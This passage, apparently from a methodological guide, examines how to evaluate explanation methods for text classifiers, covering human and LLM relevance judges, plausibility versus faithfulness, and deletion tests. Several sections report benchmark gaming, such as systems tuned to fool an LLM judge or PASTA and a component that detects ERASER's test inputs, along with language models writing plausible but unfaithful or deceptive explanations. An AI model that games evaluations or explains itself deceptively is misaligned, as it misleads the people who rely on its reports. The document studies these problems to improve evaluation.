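Before a model replaces people in a relevance test, people should judge a random sample of the same highlights. The sample should include highlights from every attribution method, the random highlights, and highlights for both correct and wrong predictions. The people judging it should meet the same standard as the raters the model will replace, and they shouldn't see the model's answers. The experimenter should first choose the model version and prompt using other items. Brassard and colleagues tried several prompts and kept the ones that best matched the human majority, which can make a model look better than it will be on new explanations.

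The model's agreement with people should be reported alongside people's agreement with each other. The fair way to measure them is to leave out each person in turn and compare both that person and the model with the majority of the others. This avoids giving people the advantage they had in ACORN and PASTA.

A single agreement figure can still hide a serious fault. Suppose people and a model judge 100 of method A's highlights:

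| | Model: relevant | Model: irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| **People: relevant** | 65 | 5 |
| **People: irrelevant** | 18 | 12 |

The model agrees with people on 77 of 100 highlights, but it approves 18 of the 30 that people reject. Kappa is 0.375, and even with 300 highlights its 95% interval would extend about 0.13 either way. The report should give the two error rates separately. The model rejects 7% of the highlights that people judge relevant and approves 60% of those they judge irrelevant.

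Those rates also have to be similar for every method. Suppose people approve 70 percent of method B's highlights too, but B marks awkward fragments, so the model approves only 20 percent of the ones people reject. The model would then approve 83 percent of A's highlights and 71 percent of B's, a 12-point difference even though people approve both methods' highlights at the same rate.

Human ratings of a random sample can correct this error:

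corrected rate = model's rate on all highlights + (people's rate − model's rate on the sample).

If the model approves 83 percent of 1,000 highlights from method A, and on another 200 highlights the model approves 83 percent but people approve 70 percent, the corrected rate is 83 + (70 − 83), or 70 percent. With the error rates in the table, the margin of error is ±6.8 points. The 200 human verdicts alone would give ±6.4, so using this model doesn't help. If it disagreed with people on only 5 percent of highlights, equally often in each direction, the margin would shrink to ±4.2 points, and the model would be worth using.

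A judge that passes these checks can still fail once developers optimise for it. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, compared how people and a language model ranked 75 search systems. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.89 overall but only 0.51 among the top 20 systems. One team had deliberately built a system that ordered its results by a language model's relevance judgements, and it ranked 5th according to the automatic judge but 28th according to people. When Clarke and Dietz simulated reordering every system's results by the judge's own scores, tau among the top five fell to −0.40. People had judged only 27 queries, so the exact positions are uncertain.

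Explanation methods run the same risk. Kazmierczak and colleagues adjusted one method to produce image explanations that PASTA would score highly. In one example, optimising for PASTA alone raised the PASTA score from 4.13 to 4.32 but lowered a measure of faithfulness from 0.098 to 0.033. If developers have used a judge to tune a method, people should do the final comparison.

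## Whether agreement among people shows that an explanation is faithful

Imagine that the hotel-review test has gone as well as it could. The classifier labels 95 percent of new reviews correctly, and a large, varied group of raters agrees almost unanimously that the highlighted words support the label. It's tempting to conclude that the classifier used those words. The reasoning goes like this:

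1. People agree that the highlighted words are good evidence for the label.
2. The classifier is usually right.
3. A classifier that is usually right probably relies on good evidence.
4. Therefore, the classifier probably relied on the highlighted words.

The ratings support the claim about people, and the classifier's accuracy is easy to check. The conclusion can still be false, because a classifier can be accurate without using good evidence, and because a review often contains good evidence besides the words the method marked.

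### Different evidence, same answer

Guests who complain often mention asking for the manager, while happy guests rarely do. A classifier that relies on "manager" would label many negative reviews correctly, although the word isn't a complaint. As with the "Tuesday" classifier, raters would still approve of an explanation that marked "rude" instead.

The problem remains even if the classifier relies only on real complaints. When a review mentions rude staff, a smoky room and a cold breakfast, the classifier may rely on the smoky room alone. Raters will accept any of the three complaints as evidence, so their approval can't show which one the classifier used.

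Real models also reach the same answer in more than one way. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that language models may keep predicting a sentiment after someone has removed every word that expresses one. The removed words can't have been necessary for the prediction, though most people would have picked them as the reason for it. They also cite evidence that models with similar accuracy can have very different explanations. This is weaker support, because an unreliable explanation method could produce different explanations even for models that work alike.

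Raters can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading more carefully, because they see the text but not the model's computation. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) gives an extreme example from image classification. The output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture, can look like a sensible explanation of what an image classifier used, even though the edge detector never runs the classifier.

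*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, reports the view that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable evaluates the model's accuracy, not the explanation's faithfulness. If an experimenter already knows that the highlights are faithful, sensible highlights are favorable evidence about the classifier. But this inference depends on the highlights being faithful, so the check can't also test whether they are.

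### How much approval is worth

Approval isn't worthless, but its value depends on what else could have produced it. Suppose the classifier relies on sensible evidence in 90 percent of reviews, and the experimenter doesn't know which of these methods made the highlights:

| What the method marks | Highlights that raters approve |
|---|---|
| The sentence the classifier relied on | 90% |
| A random sentence | 51% |
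| The sentence that best supports the label, chosen without running the classifier | 100% |

The 51 percent comes from the hotel-review test. If the experimenter considers the faithful method and the random one equally likely, one approved highlight raises the probability of the faithful method from 50 percent to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.51), or 64 percent. If the alternative is the method that simply highlights text supporting the label, the same approval lowers the probability to 0.90 / (0.90 + 1.00), or 47 percent. Beating random highlights is therefore some evidence that a method isn't random, but it isn't evidence that the method does more than find support for the label.

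Adding raters doesn't help much, because they all see the same page. Adding reviews would eventually separate a method that raters approve 90 percent of the time from one they always approve. But to know that a faithful method should score 90 percent, the experimenter would need to know how often the classifier relies on sensible evidence, which is one of the things the explanations were supposed to reveal.

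### Jacovi and Goldberg's argument

In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful. To compare an explanation with the model's reasoning, a person would have to know that reasoning already, and anyone who knew it wouldn't need the explanation.

They reject human rationales as a standard for similar reasons. Nobody can say for certain what a model did, and people's marks reflect what it should have done. Judging explanations by these marks is especially misleading when the prediction is wrong, because a faithful explanation may need to show a reason that no sensible person would have marked.

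People's marks may not accurately record their own reasons. Someone who marks "the staff were rude" might have called the review negative without that sentence, because the review also complains about the smoke and the cold breakfast. An experimenter could check this by deleting the marked sentence and asking new raters to label the review. If nearly all of them still answer "negative", the label didn't depend on the sentence, even though the sentence was good evidence for it.

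A recent master's thesis shows how easily agreement with people can be mistaken for faithfulness to the model. In *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, Aziz (2026) had eight people rate explanations of hate-speech classifications for 100 posts. Their ratings of faithfulness had almost no correlation (r below 0.03) with a "ground truth", which was the set of words that human annotators had marked in HateXplain. Aziz concluded that people couldn't tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, but the classifier may have relied on words other than those the annotators marked. The result therefore shows only that the ratings didn't track agreement with the annotators, and leaves open whether they tracked the words the classifier used.

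Another result from the thesis doesn't depend on that standard. When the classification was wrong, participants' trust in the output was 96 to 98 percent of what it was when the classification was right. With only eight participants, it's hard to say how typical this is.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating better decisions by users as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users find the punctuation odd, reject those outputs and make better decisions, even though the highlights never show what the model relied on.

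The argument that people would already need to know the model's reasoning is a convincing reason not to measure faithfulness with their ratings, but it doesn't prove that the ratings contain no information about faithfulness. A doctor can often guess a hidden condition from its symptoms. Readers might likewise be good at guessing what a model used, even though they can't see it, but this would need to be tested.

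### Asking people which step mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this directly in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They used two reasoning models, which write out a long solution before giving an answer, and asked people which earlier sentence in the solution had influenced a later one.

To find the correct answers, the researchers chose a target sentence from a solution. They deleted one earlier sentence, kept all the others, and had the model write the target again. If the new sentence meant something different, the deleted sentence counted as an influence on the target. A language model scored how similar the old and new sentences were on a ten-point scale. The researchers counted scores of 2 or less as a change and scores of 8 or more as no change, and left out the rest. They checked 200 of these judgements by hand and found no mistakes.

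The solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which each correctly solved the same 15 school-level maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. The researchers turned the results into 50 questions, each offering four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target. Participants saw the problem and the solution up to the target. As a hint, they also saw the beginning of the sentence that the model wrote after the deletion.

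Eighty people answered all 50 questions. They spoke English as a first language, had at least a bachelor's degree, and could earn a bonus for a high score. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Individual answers, all questions | 29% |
| Individual answers, DeepSeek-R1 | 37.8% |
| Individual answers, Qwen3-32B | 20.9% |
| Most popular answer, all questions | 40% |
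| Most popular answer, where at least half agreed | 40% |

No participant got more than 48 percent right. People did no better if they had a background in science or technology, were familiar with reasoning texts, or spent longer on a question.

The 29 percent accuracy is clearly above chance for these 50 questions, but it might differ on other questions. If accuracy varied between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval for similar questions would be about 23 to 35 percent.

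At least half of the participants chose the same answer on 25 questions, and that answer was right on 10 of them. (The abstract gives 42 percent instead of 40, but no number of right answers out of 25 equals 42 percent.) A group choosing at random would get 10 or more right about 7 percent of the time, so this isn't clearly better than chance. The 95% interval is wide, from 23 to 59 percent.

The most popular answers seem to contain some information. They were correct on 20 of the 50 questions (40 percent), which would happen by chance only about 1 percent of the time. They were also correct more often than a typical participant, as one would expect from majority votes when people make different errors.

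The degree of agreement did not predict which answers were right. If the most popular answer was right on 20 of the 50 questions, including 10 of the 25 with strong agreement, it was also right on 10 of the 25 with weak agreement. Trusting only the answers with strong agreement would therefore not have improved accuracy. Levy and colleagues report that accuracy even fell as agreement rose, but few questions had very high agreement, so the decline could easily be due to chance.

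Participants did moderately better than chance on DeepSeek-R1 and worse than chance on Qwen3-32B, so the overall 29 percent describes neither model. Worse than chance means that readers were drawn to the wrong sentences. The statistical test of the difference between models accounted for variation between participants but not between questions. With only about 25 questions per model, the test probably makes the difference look more certain than it is.

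### What deleting a sentence can miss

Deletion can miss a relevant sentence when its information is repeated elsewhere, as one of the questions shows. In the problem, Seattle has 20 sheep and Charleston has four times as many. The target sentence says that Charleston has 4 times 20 sheep. Most people chose an early sentence stating that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. This choice counted as wrong because the model still wrote the target sentence after the early one was deleted.

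However, the sentence just before the target repeats the same fact. The people who chose the early sentence were right that the calculation needs this fact, but the model could take it from the repetition. The original problem also stayed in place throughout.

Repetition makes the test harder. The wrong options were sentences whose deletion had no effect, so a sentence with essential but repeated information could easily become one of them. Participants could have tried to allow for this, since the instructions told them to imagine deleting only one sentence. But looking for repetition wouldn't have been enough, because the correct answer was a sentence saying that Seattle has 20 sheep, and that number also appears in an earlier sentence and in the problem.

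*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) describes a way to reduce this problem. The method tests a step once with the earlier steps intact and once with them altered, prompting the model for its answer immediately each time. If the step affects the answer only when the earlier steps are altered, the model can use the step but didn't need it. For the sheep question, the researchers would also have to alter the later sentence that repeats the fact.

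A different question shows that deletion can also exaggerate a sentence's importance. The model had calculated that 16 glasses cost $64, and the target sentence was a question about whether this was right. Most people chose the sentence that calculates the discounted price of a glass. The correct answer was the model's opening remark, "Okay, let's see." Without that remark, the model began to state the total instead of writing the question.

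Deleting the remark had an effect, but it may have been tiny. Levy and colleagues had the models always choose the most likely next word or word piece, so if deleting the remark lowered the chance of a self-check from 51 to 49 percent, the model would switch to a different sentence every time. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that even removing a comma can change a language model's output. Participants who looked for a meaningful connection could not have predicted such a switch.

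Du and colleagues avoided this problem because their resampling estimates probabilities. They called a step consequential if it changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. They found that fewer solutions to easy problems, including those in GSM8K, had any consequential step. Levy and colleagues chose GSM8K so that participants could follow the maths, but this choice also meant that many of the sentences probably made little difference to the answer.

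Even with better measurements, the important steps were still hard to identify from the text. When Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the consequential steps, capable models beat a simple baseline but scored far below the noise ceiling, the best score that random measurement error would allow. A model trained specifically for the task came close to the ceiling on solutions with a wrong final answer but remained far below it on solutions with a right one.

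The text was least informative when the model was right, which is a problem for anyone who infers faithfulness from plausible evidence and an accurate model. This may be partly because the model often didn't depend on any particular sentence. In 61 percent of the solutions the smallest tested model wrote in thinking mode, it was more likely than not to get the answer right before it wrote the first step, and this stayed true throughout. A step in such a solution can look decisive even though the right answer was already likely without it.

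Readers may also fail to notice missing reasoning. In *C2-Faith* (2026), three language models scored solutions with some of the middle steps removed. All three scored them too high compared with GPT-4.1, which had seen the full solution and the removed steps. This compares models only with another model, but it suggests that a text can read as complete after losing some of its steps.

Levy and colleagues show that people can agree that a sentence is influential and still be wrong about what happens when it is deleted. Their broader conclusion, that people fundamentally misread how models use reasoning texts, is too strong given the repeated facts, the easy problems and the difference between models. Their study asked people the causal question explicitly. Raters in an ordinary relevance test only say whether the evidence supports the label, so their agreement is an even less direct sign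 of what the model used.

### Evidence that plausibility and faithfulness go together

However, *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025; first posted in 2024) found a positive correlation between how plausible a model's written explanations were and how faithful they were by a causal measure.

Causal Faithfulness uses activation patching. The researchers run a model on the original input and again on an altered input that should reverse the answer. They then copy the model's internal activity from the original run into the altered run, one position and one layer at a time, and record how much each copy restores the original output. These measurements form a map of where in the text and in the network the output depends on the altered words. The researchers make one map for the answer and another for the explanation. The score is the cosine similarity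 of the two maps, which is 1 if they have the same pattern.

They applied this to Gemma 2, a family of language models from 2024, in three sizes, each with and without training to follow instructions. GPT-4o judged plausibility by answering six questions about each explanation. Plausibility correlated positively with Causal Faithfulness on both tasks they examined. The correlation was stronger on ComVE, which tests whether a model can recognise statements that defy common sense, than on e-SNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from or contradicts another.

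Yeo and colleagues urge caution because the sample was small. If they compared the six models, as their discussion suggests, a correlation would have to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant on either task. The pattern could also arise because larger, better-trained models both write better explanations and score higher on the causal measure. The published scores imply that Causal Faithfulness correlated with the models' accuracy at 0.98 on e-SNLI and 0.85 on ComVE.

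Experimenters usually want to know about one model's explanations, and they can't learn this from a correlation between models. Even if better models have more plausible and more faithful explanations on average, one model's most plausible explanations may not be its most faithful. To test this, researchers would need to measure both properties for many explanations from the same model.

Both measurements also have weaknesses. One of the six plausibility questions was whether the explanation accurately reflected the model's decision-making, which GPT-4o could not know. Causal Faithfulness compares where the answer and the explanation come from, but it doesn't check whether the explanation is true. A model could rely on the word "rude" both when it labels a review and when it explains the label, yet write something false about why the word mattered.

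The choice of measure can also change which models look faithful. On e-SNLI, the smallest model without instruction training had the lowest Causal Faithfulness of the six models but the second-highest score on CC-SHAP. CC-SHAP compares how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation. Yeo and colleagues argue that it is less reliable because it runs the model on unnatural inputs. They may be right, but the positive correlation they found might not hold for other measures.

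Plausibility is probably a fair guide to faithfulness in some situations. The search for irrelevant cues described earlier confirmed none in sentiment classifiers. If a classifier uses only sensible words, a faithful explanation of it will look sensible, so an implausible highlight would count against the attribution method. Even then, raters might not object if the method highlighted a sensible word that the classifier did not use.

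### Rejecting a faithful explanation

Raters can also reject a faithful highlight, such as "Tuesday" when the model did rely on that word. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of methods for explaining language models, notes that an explanation may seem unreasonable because of a fault in either the model or the explanation method. This is one reason the expert's verdicts in the European Court study are hard to interpret.

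Choosing between explanation methods by how often raters approve their highlights can favour the less faithful method. Suppose a classifier relies on sensible words in 80 of 100 reviews and on "Tuesday" in the other 20. A faithful method marks "Tuesday" in those 20 reviews, so raters approve only 80 of its highlights. If another method always marks the strongest complaint, raters approve all 100. An experimenter who picks the method with the higher score would discard the one that reveals the classifier's reliance on "Tuesday".

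A strange highlight may show something true that raters don't know. *The XAI alignment problem* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) describes a study in which neurosurgeons looked at explanations of an AI system that graded brain tumours from scans. The doctors preferred highlights that missed some important regions to highlights that included regions they considered unimportant, because the extra regions confused them. Jin and colleagues point out that a system might detect a real link between a tumour's grade and the tissue outside it. Doctors would struggle to interpret a highlight on that tissue, since nobody would yet know why it mattered.

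Most odd highlights are probably not discoveries. But a doctor can't tell whether one is from a coloured region on a scan, because it shows only which area the system used, not what it detected there. Jin and colleagues therefore want explanations to describe the highlighted features, so that doctors can follow the system's reasoning even when they would have reasoned differently.

### Tuning explanations for approval

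The risk grows when developers tune a highlighting method for approval. In the example with 100 reviews, the faithful method can gain approval only in the 20 reviews where it marks "Tuesday". If the classifier stays the same, each gain requires replacing a faithful highlight with an unfaithful one. In the image example, optimising for predicted human ratings did lower a measure of faithfulness.

Developers could instead change the classifier so that it stops relying on "Tuesday", which would raise approval without making the explanation less faithful. This is a good idea when the cue comes from a flaw in the training data. But Jin and colleagues warn that forcing a model to use the same reasons as people may make it less accurate, because machines can learn useful patterns that people don't use.

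Developers usually train language models to produce responses that people prefer. Aziz notes that this training often leads models to write fluent explanations that seem credible but don't describe the model's computation.

Persuasiveness can be a bad target even when an explanation is about the world rather than the model. *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* reports an experiment in which 589 people judged news headlines. Deceptive AI-written explanations persuaded them more than honest ones, although people found logically invalid explanations less credible. A developer who kept the most persuasive explanations would therefore have kept deceptive ones. The experiment tested whether explanations were honest about the headlines, not whether they were faithful to a model.

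Jin and colleagues reject plausibility as a goal partly because of its effect on trust. People normally expect a convincing explanation to go with a sound decision. If a system explains its mistakes as convincingly as its correct answers, users may accept the mistakes, or they may notice the mismatch and stop trusting the system. In either case, the explanations don't help them decide when to overrule it. For example, a doctor who accepts every recommendation because the explanations are always convincing will be as accurate as the system.

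They still consider plausibility useful as an intermediate measure. An experimenter can use it as a proxy for how people will interpret an explanation, then test whether the explanation helps them verify decisions, detect bias or learn something new. To help people verify decisions, explanations should look plausible when the model is right and implausible when it is wrong. The hotel-review test would therefore need to compare approval on correct and wrong predictions. For example, 85 percent approval on correct predictions and 30 percent on wrong ones would be more useful than 95 percent on both.

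Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical system would do very well by this standard, because it highlights words when it is right and punctuation when it is wrong. Jin and colleagues don't endorse such a system, because they also require explanations to truthfully reflect the model's decision process, and they say researchers must validate this separately.

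## Testing the model alongside the raters

Raters can't see what affected the classifier, so the experimenter has to find out by using the same highlights the raters judged to edit the review, then running the classifier again.

### Running both tests on the same highlights

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the items. Each has a review, the label the classifier gave it, the method's highlight and a random highlight of the same length.
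2. Have raters judge both highlights without seeing any results from the classifier.
3. Run the classifier on the full review, on the review without the method's highlight, and on that highlight alone. Each time, record the probability of the original label, even if the classifier now prefers the other one.
4. Repeat the two edited runs with the random highlight.
5. Match the raters' verdicts with the classifier's results, item by item.

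For 100 reviews this takes 500 runs, which cost almost nothing with a small classifier.

The edits must remove exactly the words that raters saw highlighted. When a method scores every word, the experimenter has to choose how to turn the scores into highlights. Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) found in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification* that changing this conversion could make a model's highlights look more like human ones without changing its predictions. If raters judge one set of highlighted words and the experimenter deletes another, the two results aren't about the same evidence.

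### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues defined the two standard measurements for their ERASER benchmark. If p is the probability that the classifier gives to its original label, then

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the evidence)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(evidence alone).

Suppose the classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being negative. Without "the staff were rude", the probability falls to 0.35, and with only those words it is 0.80. Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.35, or 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80, or 0.10. Both results favour the explanation, because the probability falls by more than half without the evidence but only slightly with the evidence alone.

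Suppose the method marks "breakfast was cold" in the same review, and deleting those words leaves the probability at 0.88, so comprehensiveness is only 0.02. Raters may find the cold breakfast as relevant as the rude staff, but deleting the phrase barely changes the classifier's probability.

Comprehensiveness can also be negative, as it probably would be for "spotless rooms".

A lower number means better sufficiency, which can be confusing. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) reverses the scale by subtracting the drop from 1, so a drop of 0.10 becomes a score of 0.90. A report should say which version it uses.

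### Comparing the verdicts with the classifier

Say raters judge 100 highlighted spans, one from each review. The experimenter has decided in advance to call a span influential if its comprehensiveness is at least 0.10, and inert otherwise. These are the hypothetical results:

| | Influential | Inert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relevant** | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| **Irrelevant** | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

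Half of the 100 spans are influential. Of the 70 that raters call relevant, 40 are influential, so a "relevant" verdict raises the chance that a span is influential only from 50 to 57 percent. An "irrelevant" verdict lowers it to 33 percent. The verdicts match the deletion test on 60 spans, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.20.

This test needs the random highlights too. If 45 of 100 random spans are also influential, the method is hardly better than chance at finding text that affects the classifier, even if raters judge its highlights relevant. Because the cut-off of 0.10 is arbitrary, the experimenter should repeat the table with a lower and a higher cut-off, and report the average comprehensiveness for relevant and for irrelevant spans.

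### What to do with each kind of span

The 40 relevant and influential spans are the least worrying, but the raters' judgments and the classifier's output may still depend on different words in them. If the span is "the staff were rude when we arrived on Tuesday", raters may judge it relevant because of "rude" while the classifier's output depends on "Tuesday". Deleting the words one at a time in a sample of these spans would reveal such cases.

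When a span is relevant but inert, the classifier may not have used it, or it may have had other evidence that was just as good. To tell these apart, the experimenter can delete the review's complaints one at a time and then all together. If confidence drops sharply only when all of them are gone, the classifier could have used any of them. If it stays high even then, the classifier is relying on something else. Until this is settled, nobody should present the span to users as the reason for the label. It can still help a user who only wants to check whether the label is right.

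The 10 irrelevant but influential spans deserve the most attention because they may reveal a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data without being a reason for it. The experimenter should read them all and look for shared words. If "Tuesday" keeps appearing, the experimenter should change it to "Wednesday" in negative reviews and add "on Tuesday" to positive ones. These edits keep the text natural and the guest's opinion unchanged. If the probability of "negative" falls after the first edit and rises after the second, the classifier uses the word.

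The experimenter can then look for the cause in the training data, such as a run of complaints from Tuesday arrivals, and add enough other Tuesday reviews to remove the correlation. After retraining the classifier, the experimenter can check whether this worked by making the same edits to new reviews. But some of the ten spans may be harmless. Deleting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and raters may have missed why a detail matters, as most people would with the dates in the European Court case. An expert should review the spans before anyone trains the classifier to ignore them.

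The remaining 20 spans, which are irrelevant and inert, are mostly evidence against the attribution method. One exception is a repeated cue. If the review mentions Tuesday twice, deleting one mention may change nothing, so the experimenter should also try deleting both.

### Human rationales under the same tests

Evidence that people choose can also have little effect on a model's prediction. Carton and colleagues took human rationales from six datasets and ran both measurements on four kinds of model. For RoBERTa, a 2019 language model and the most accurate of the four, average comprehensiveness was only about 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the dataset, and it was much lower for the simpler models. For sufficiency, however, RoBERTa did worse than logistic regression or random forests, two older and simpler kinds of model, on five of the six datasets.

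The people's marks were the same in every case, so these differences came from the models. The scores also kept changing during training after RoBERTa's accuracy levelled off. An attribution method that scores 0.5 on one classifier is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 0.4 on another.

One Wikipedia comment shows how the measurements can go wrong. It contained two personal attacks, but the person had marked only the first. The model was as confident when given only the marked attack as when given the full comment, yet deleting that attack lowered its confidence by only 0.001, because the second attack was still there. In the table of 100 spans, the marked attack would count as relevant but inert.

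Another comment read "makes sense. have a good one." The model correctly labelled it as containing no attack, and the annotator had marked nothing. This empty rationale scored 0.971 for sufficiency on the reversed scale, simply because the model also answers "no attack" when it sees no text at all. Carton and colleagues fixed this by comparing each result with the model's confidence on an empty input:

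normalised sufficiency = (p(evidence alone) − p(empty text)) / (p(full text) − p(empty text)).

In the hotel example, if the classifier gives an empty review a 0.10 probability of being negative, normalised sufficiency is (0.80 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 0.88. If it gives an empty review 0.70, the score is only 0.50, because the classifier already rates a review with no text as probably negative. Dividing comprehensiveness by the same denominator normalises it too. On the Wikipedia comments, normalisation showed that the rationales for "no attack" were barely more informative than an empty text.

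A low score can also result from a flaw in the model. One task was to decide whether a man who sits on a couch can be lying down on it. When the model was given only the words that a person had marked, its confidence in the label fell to almost nothing. Carton and colleagues attribute this to the model's failure to learn that sitting and lying down conflict, so the low score doesn't mean that the person chose poor evidence.

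### Language models that mark their own evidence

In *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification* (2024; revised version, ACL 2026), Brandl and Eberle evaluated self-explanations, in which a language model picks out the words behind its own classification. They tested plausibility by using Cohen's kappa to compare the models' chosen words with human rationales, and faithfulness by masking words to see how the predictions changed. They also tested attribution methods, which tended to pick out structural tokens rather than the words people mark.

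The masking comparison wasn't quite even. The researchers ordered the words in human rationales and self-explanations by how much each affected the model, but they ordered the attribution methods' words by the methods' own scores. The first ordering already contains information from the model, which gives the human and self-explained words an advantage. It would be fairer to mask each set of words all at once, with the same number of words in each set.

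*Mind the Gap*, a 2025 study, tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks. The models' self-explanations largely agreed with human judgement, but a gap remained between how plausible the explanations were and how the models actually reasoned. When raters approve a self-explanation, it therefore needs the same follow-up as any other highlight they approve.

### When the edited text is unnatural

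Deleting "rude" leaves the ungrammatical "the staff were when we arrived on Tuesday". The classifier learned from complete sentences, so its confidence may fall because the sentence is broken, even if "rude" did not affect the original prediction. Deleting random highlights of the same length and form partly controls for this. The experimenter should also replace the highlighted span with neutral words, such as "there" for "rude", and check whether the result holds.

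Another option is to retrain the model on incomplete texts. Carton and colleagues tested RoBERTa on texts reduced to their human rationales, both with and without retraining it on such texts. On four of the six datasets, at least one of these versions was more accurate than RoBERTa with the full texts. On the reading test MultiRC, the original model's confidence fell by about 0.15 when given only the rationales, yet its accuracy rose. A drop in confidence therefore doesn't always mean that the evidence is inadequate. However, the retrained model's accuracy shows only how much information the evidence contains, not whether the original model used that information.

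Unnatural inputs also make the scores easy to manipulate. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports an attempt to game ERASER with a component that detects the shortened texts used in the test. On a dataset about medical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness of highlights based on attention from 0.13 to 0.61, while the model's F1 score for the task stayed at 58.2. Even the score for random highlights rose from 0.05 to 0.65. Few developers would do this deliberately, but the result shows that a model can behave quite differently on shortened texts than on the texts it normally receives.

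Researchers can sometimes change the model's internal activity instead of the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An internal feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and activated one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The explanation that the model identifies the state before naming its capital predicted this change, and the experiment could have shown the prediction to be wrong.

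This takes far more work than deleting words, and the researchers found the features using a second model trained to imitate the first. But Šekrst and Geld make the useful general point that the check should be independent of the explanation. This matters for highlights because some methods, such as MaRC in the European Court study, search for spans that do well on deletion tests. Their high scores on those tests are partly a result of that search, so the experimenter should also test the highlights another way, such as by swapping words.

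### When the measurements disagree

Suppose that "breakfast was cold", shown alone, gives a probability of 0.85. The two candidate highlights for the hotel review now compare as follows:

| Highlight | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "the staff were rude" | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| "breakfast was cold" | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The rude staff ranks higher on comprehensiveness, and the cold breakfast ranks higher on sufficiency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Each can also conflict in this way with a third measure, infidelity, which checks how well a method's scores predict the effects of many small changes to the input.

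They examined eight measures of faithfulness and sorted them into three families. Each tests a different claim:

| Claim about the explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| The output depends on the marked parts | Remove or alter them and see whether confidence falls |
| The marked parts are enough, or the rest doesn't matter | Keep only those parts, or alter the others, and see whether confidence holds |
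| The scores show how much each part matters | Change many parts and compare the effects with the scores |

A highlight alone doesn't show which of these claims is meant. Shanklin and colleagues argue that experimenters should therefore choose a measure to suit the explanation's purpose, instead of looking for a single correct one.

Their main example is credit scoring. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley method splits the 4 points equally, so the first two factors get 2 each, and a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting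 either listed one.

A test that changes one factor at a time would rank the omitted factors first, which is more useful to the applicant. But if either factor alone were enough to trigger the penalty, correcting just one would change nothing, so neither would appear to matter. The two attacks in the Wikipedia comment pose the same problem.

The argument is convincing for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which measure different things, but it doesn't explain away every disagreement. If deleting a span lowers confidence but replacing it with neutral words doesn't, the deletion may have been a poor measurement. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement is part of the claim or a source of error. Their proof shows that opposite rankings are possible, but not how common they are with real classifiers.

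Comprehensiveness is the natural main measure for the hotel test, because the question is whether the highlighted words affected the label. The experimenter should choose it before seeing the results and report sufficiency alongside it.

### Randomising the model's weights

An explanation of a trained classifier should depend on what the classifier learned. To check this, the experimenter copies the classifier, replaces its weights (the numbers that training adjusted) with random ones, and runs the attribution method again on the same reviews and labels. The highlights should change. In a 100-word review, two unrelated sets of five words would overlap by only 5 percent on average, so if most of the top five words stay the same, the method is responding mainly to the text.

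An edge detector would fail this check for images. A program that marks the strongest complaint in a review without running the classifier would fail too, although raters might approve everything it marked. Raters can also judge highlights from the randomised classifier for comparison. If they approve 70 percent of these and 72 percent of the highlights from the trained classifier, their approval depends very little on what the classifier learned.

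Passing the check proves much less than failing it, since a method that picked words at random would also pass. The check requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't run it on a closed model. It also doesn't work for self-explanations, because a language model with random weights can't write a meaningful explanation.

### Predicting the model from its explanations

An explanation can pass all these tests and still not help anyone understand the model. Forward simulation tests whether it helps by asking people to predict the model's output. Baer, Zhang and colleagues used this method to study how accurate an explanation needs to be to help people (*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 2026).

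Their 200 participants looked at wavy lines and predicted whether an AI would put each in class A or class B. Every line contained a peak or a dip that determined its class, hidden among random bumps of similar size. A coloured band showed which part of the line the AI had supposedly used, but not whether to look for a peak or a dip. The band was in the right place for one group, but for the other three the researchers shifted it so that only 85, 70 or 55 percent of it covered the right part. Everyone practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted 20 more without it. The researchers simulated the AI's answers, so they knew what a correct explanation was.

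Guessing would give 50 percent:

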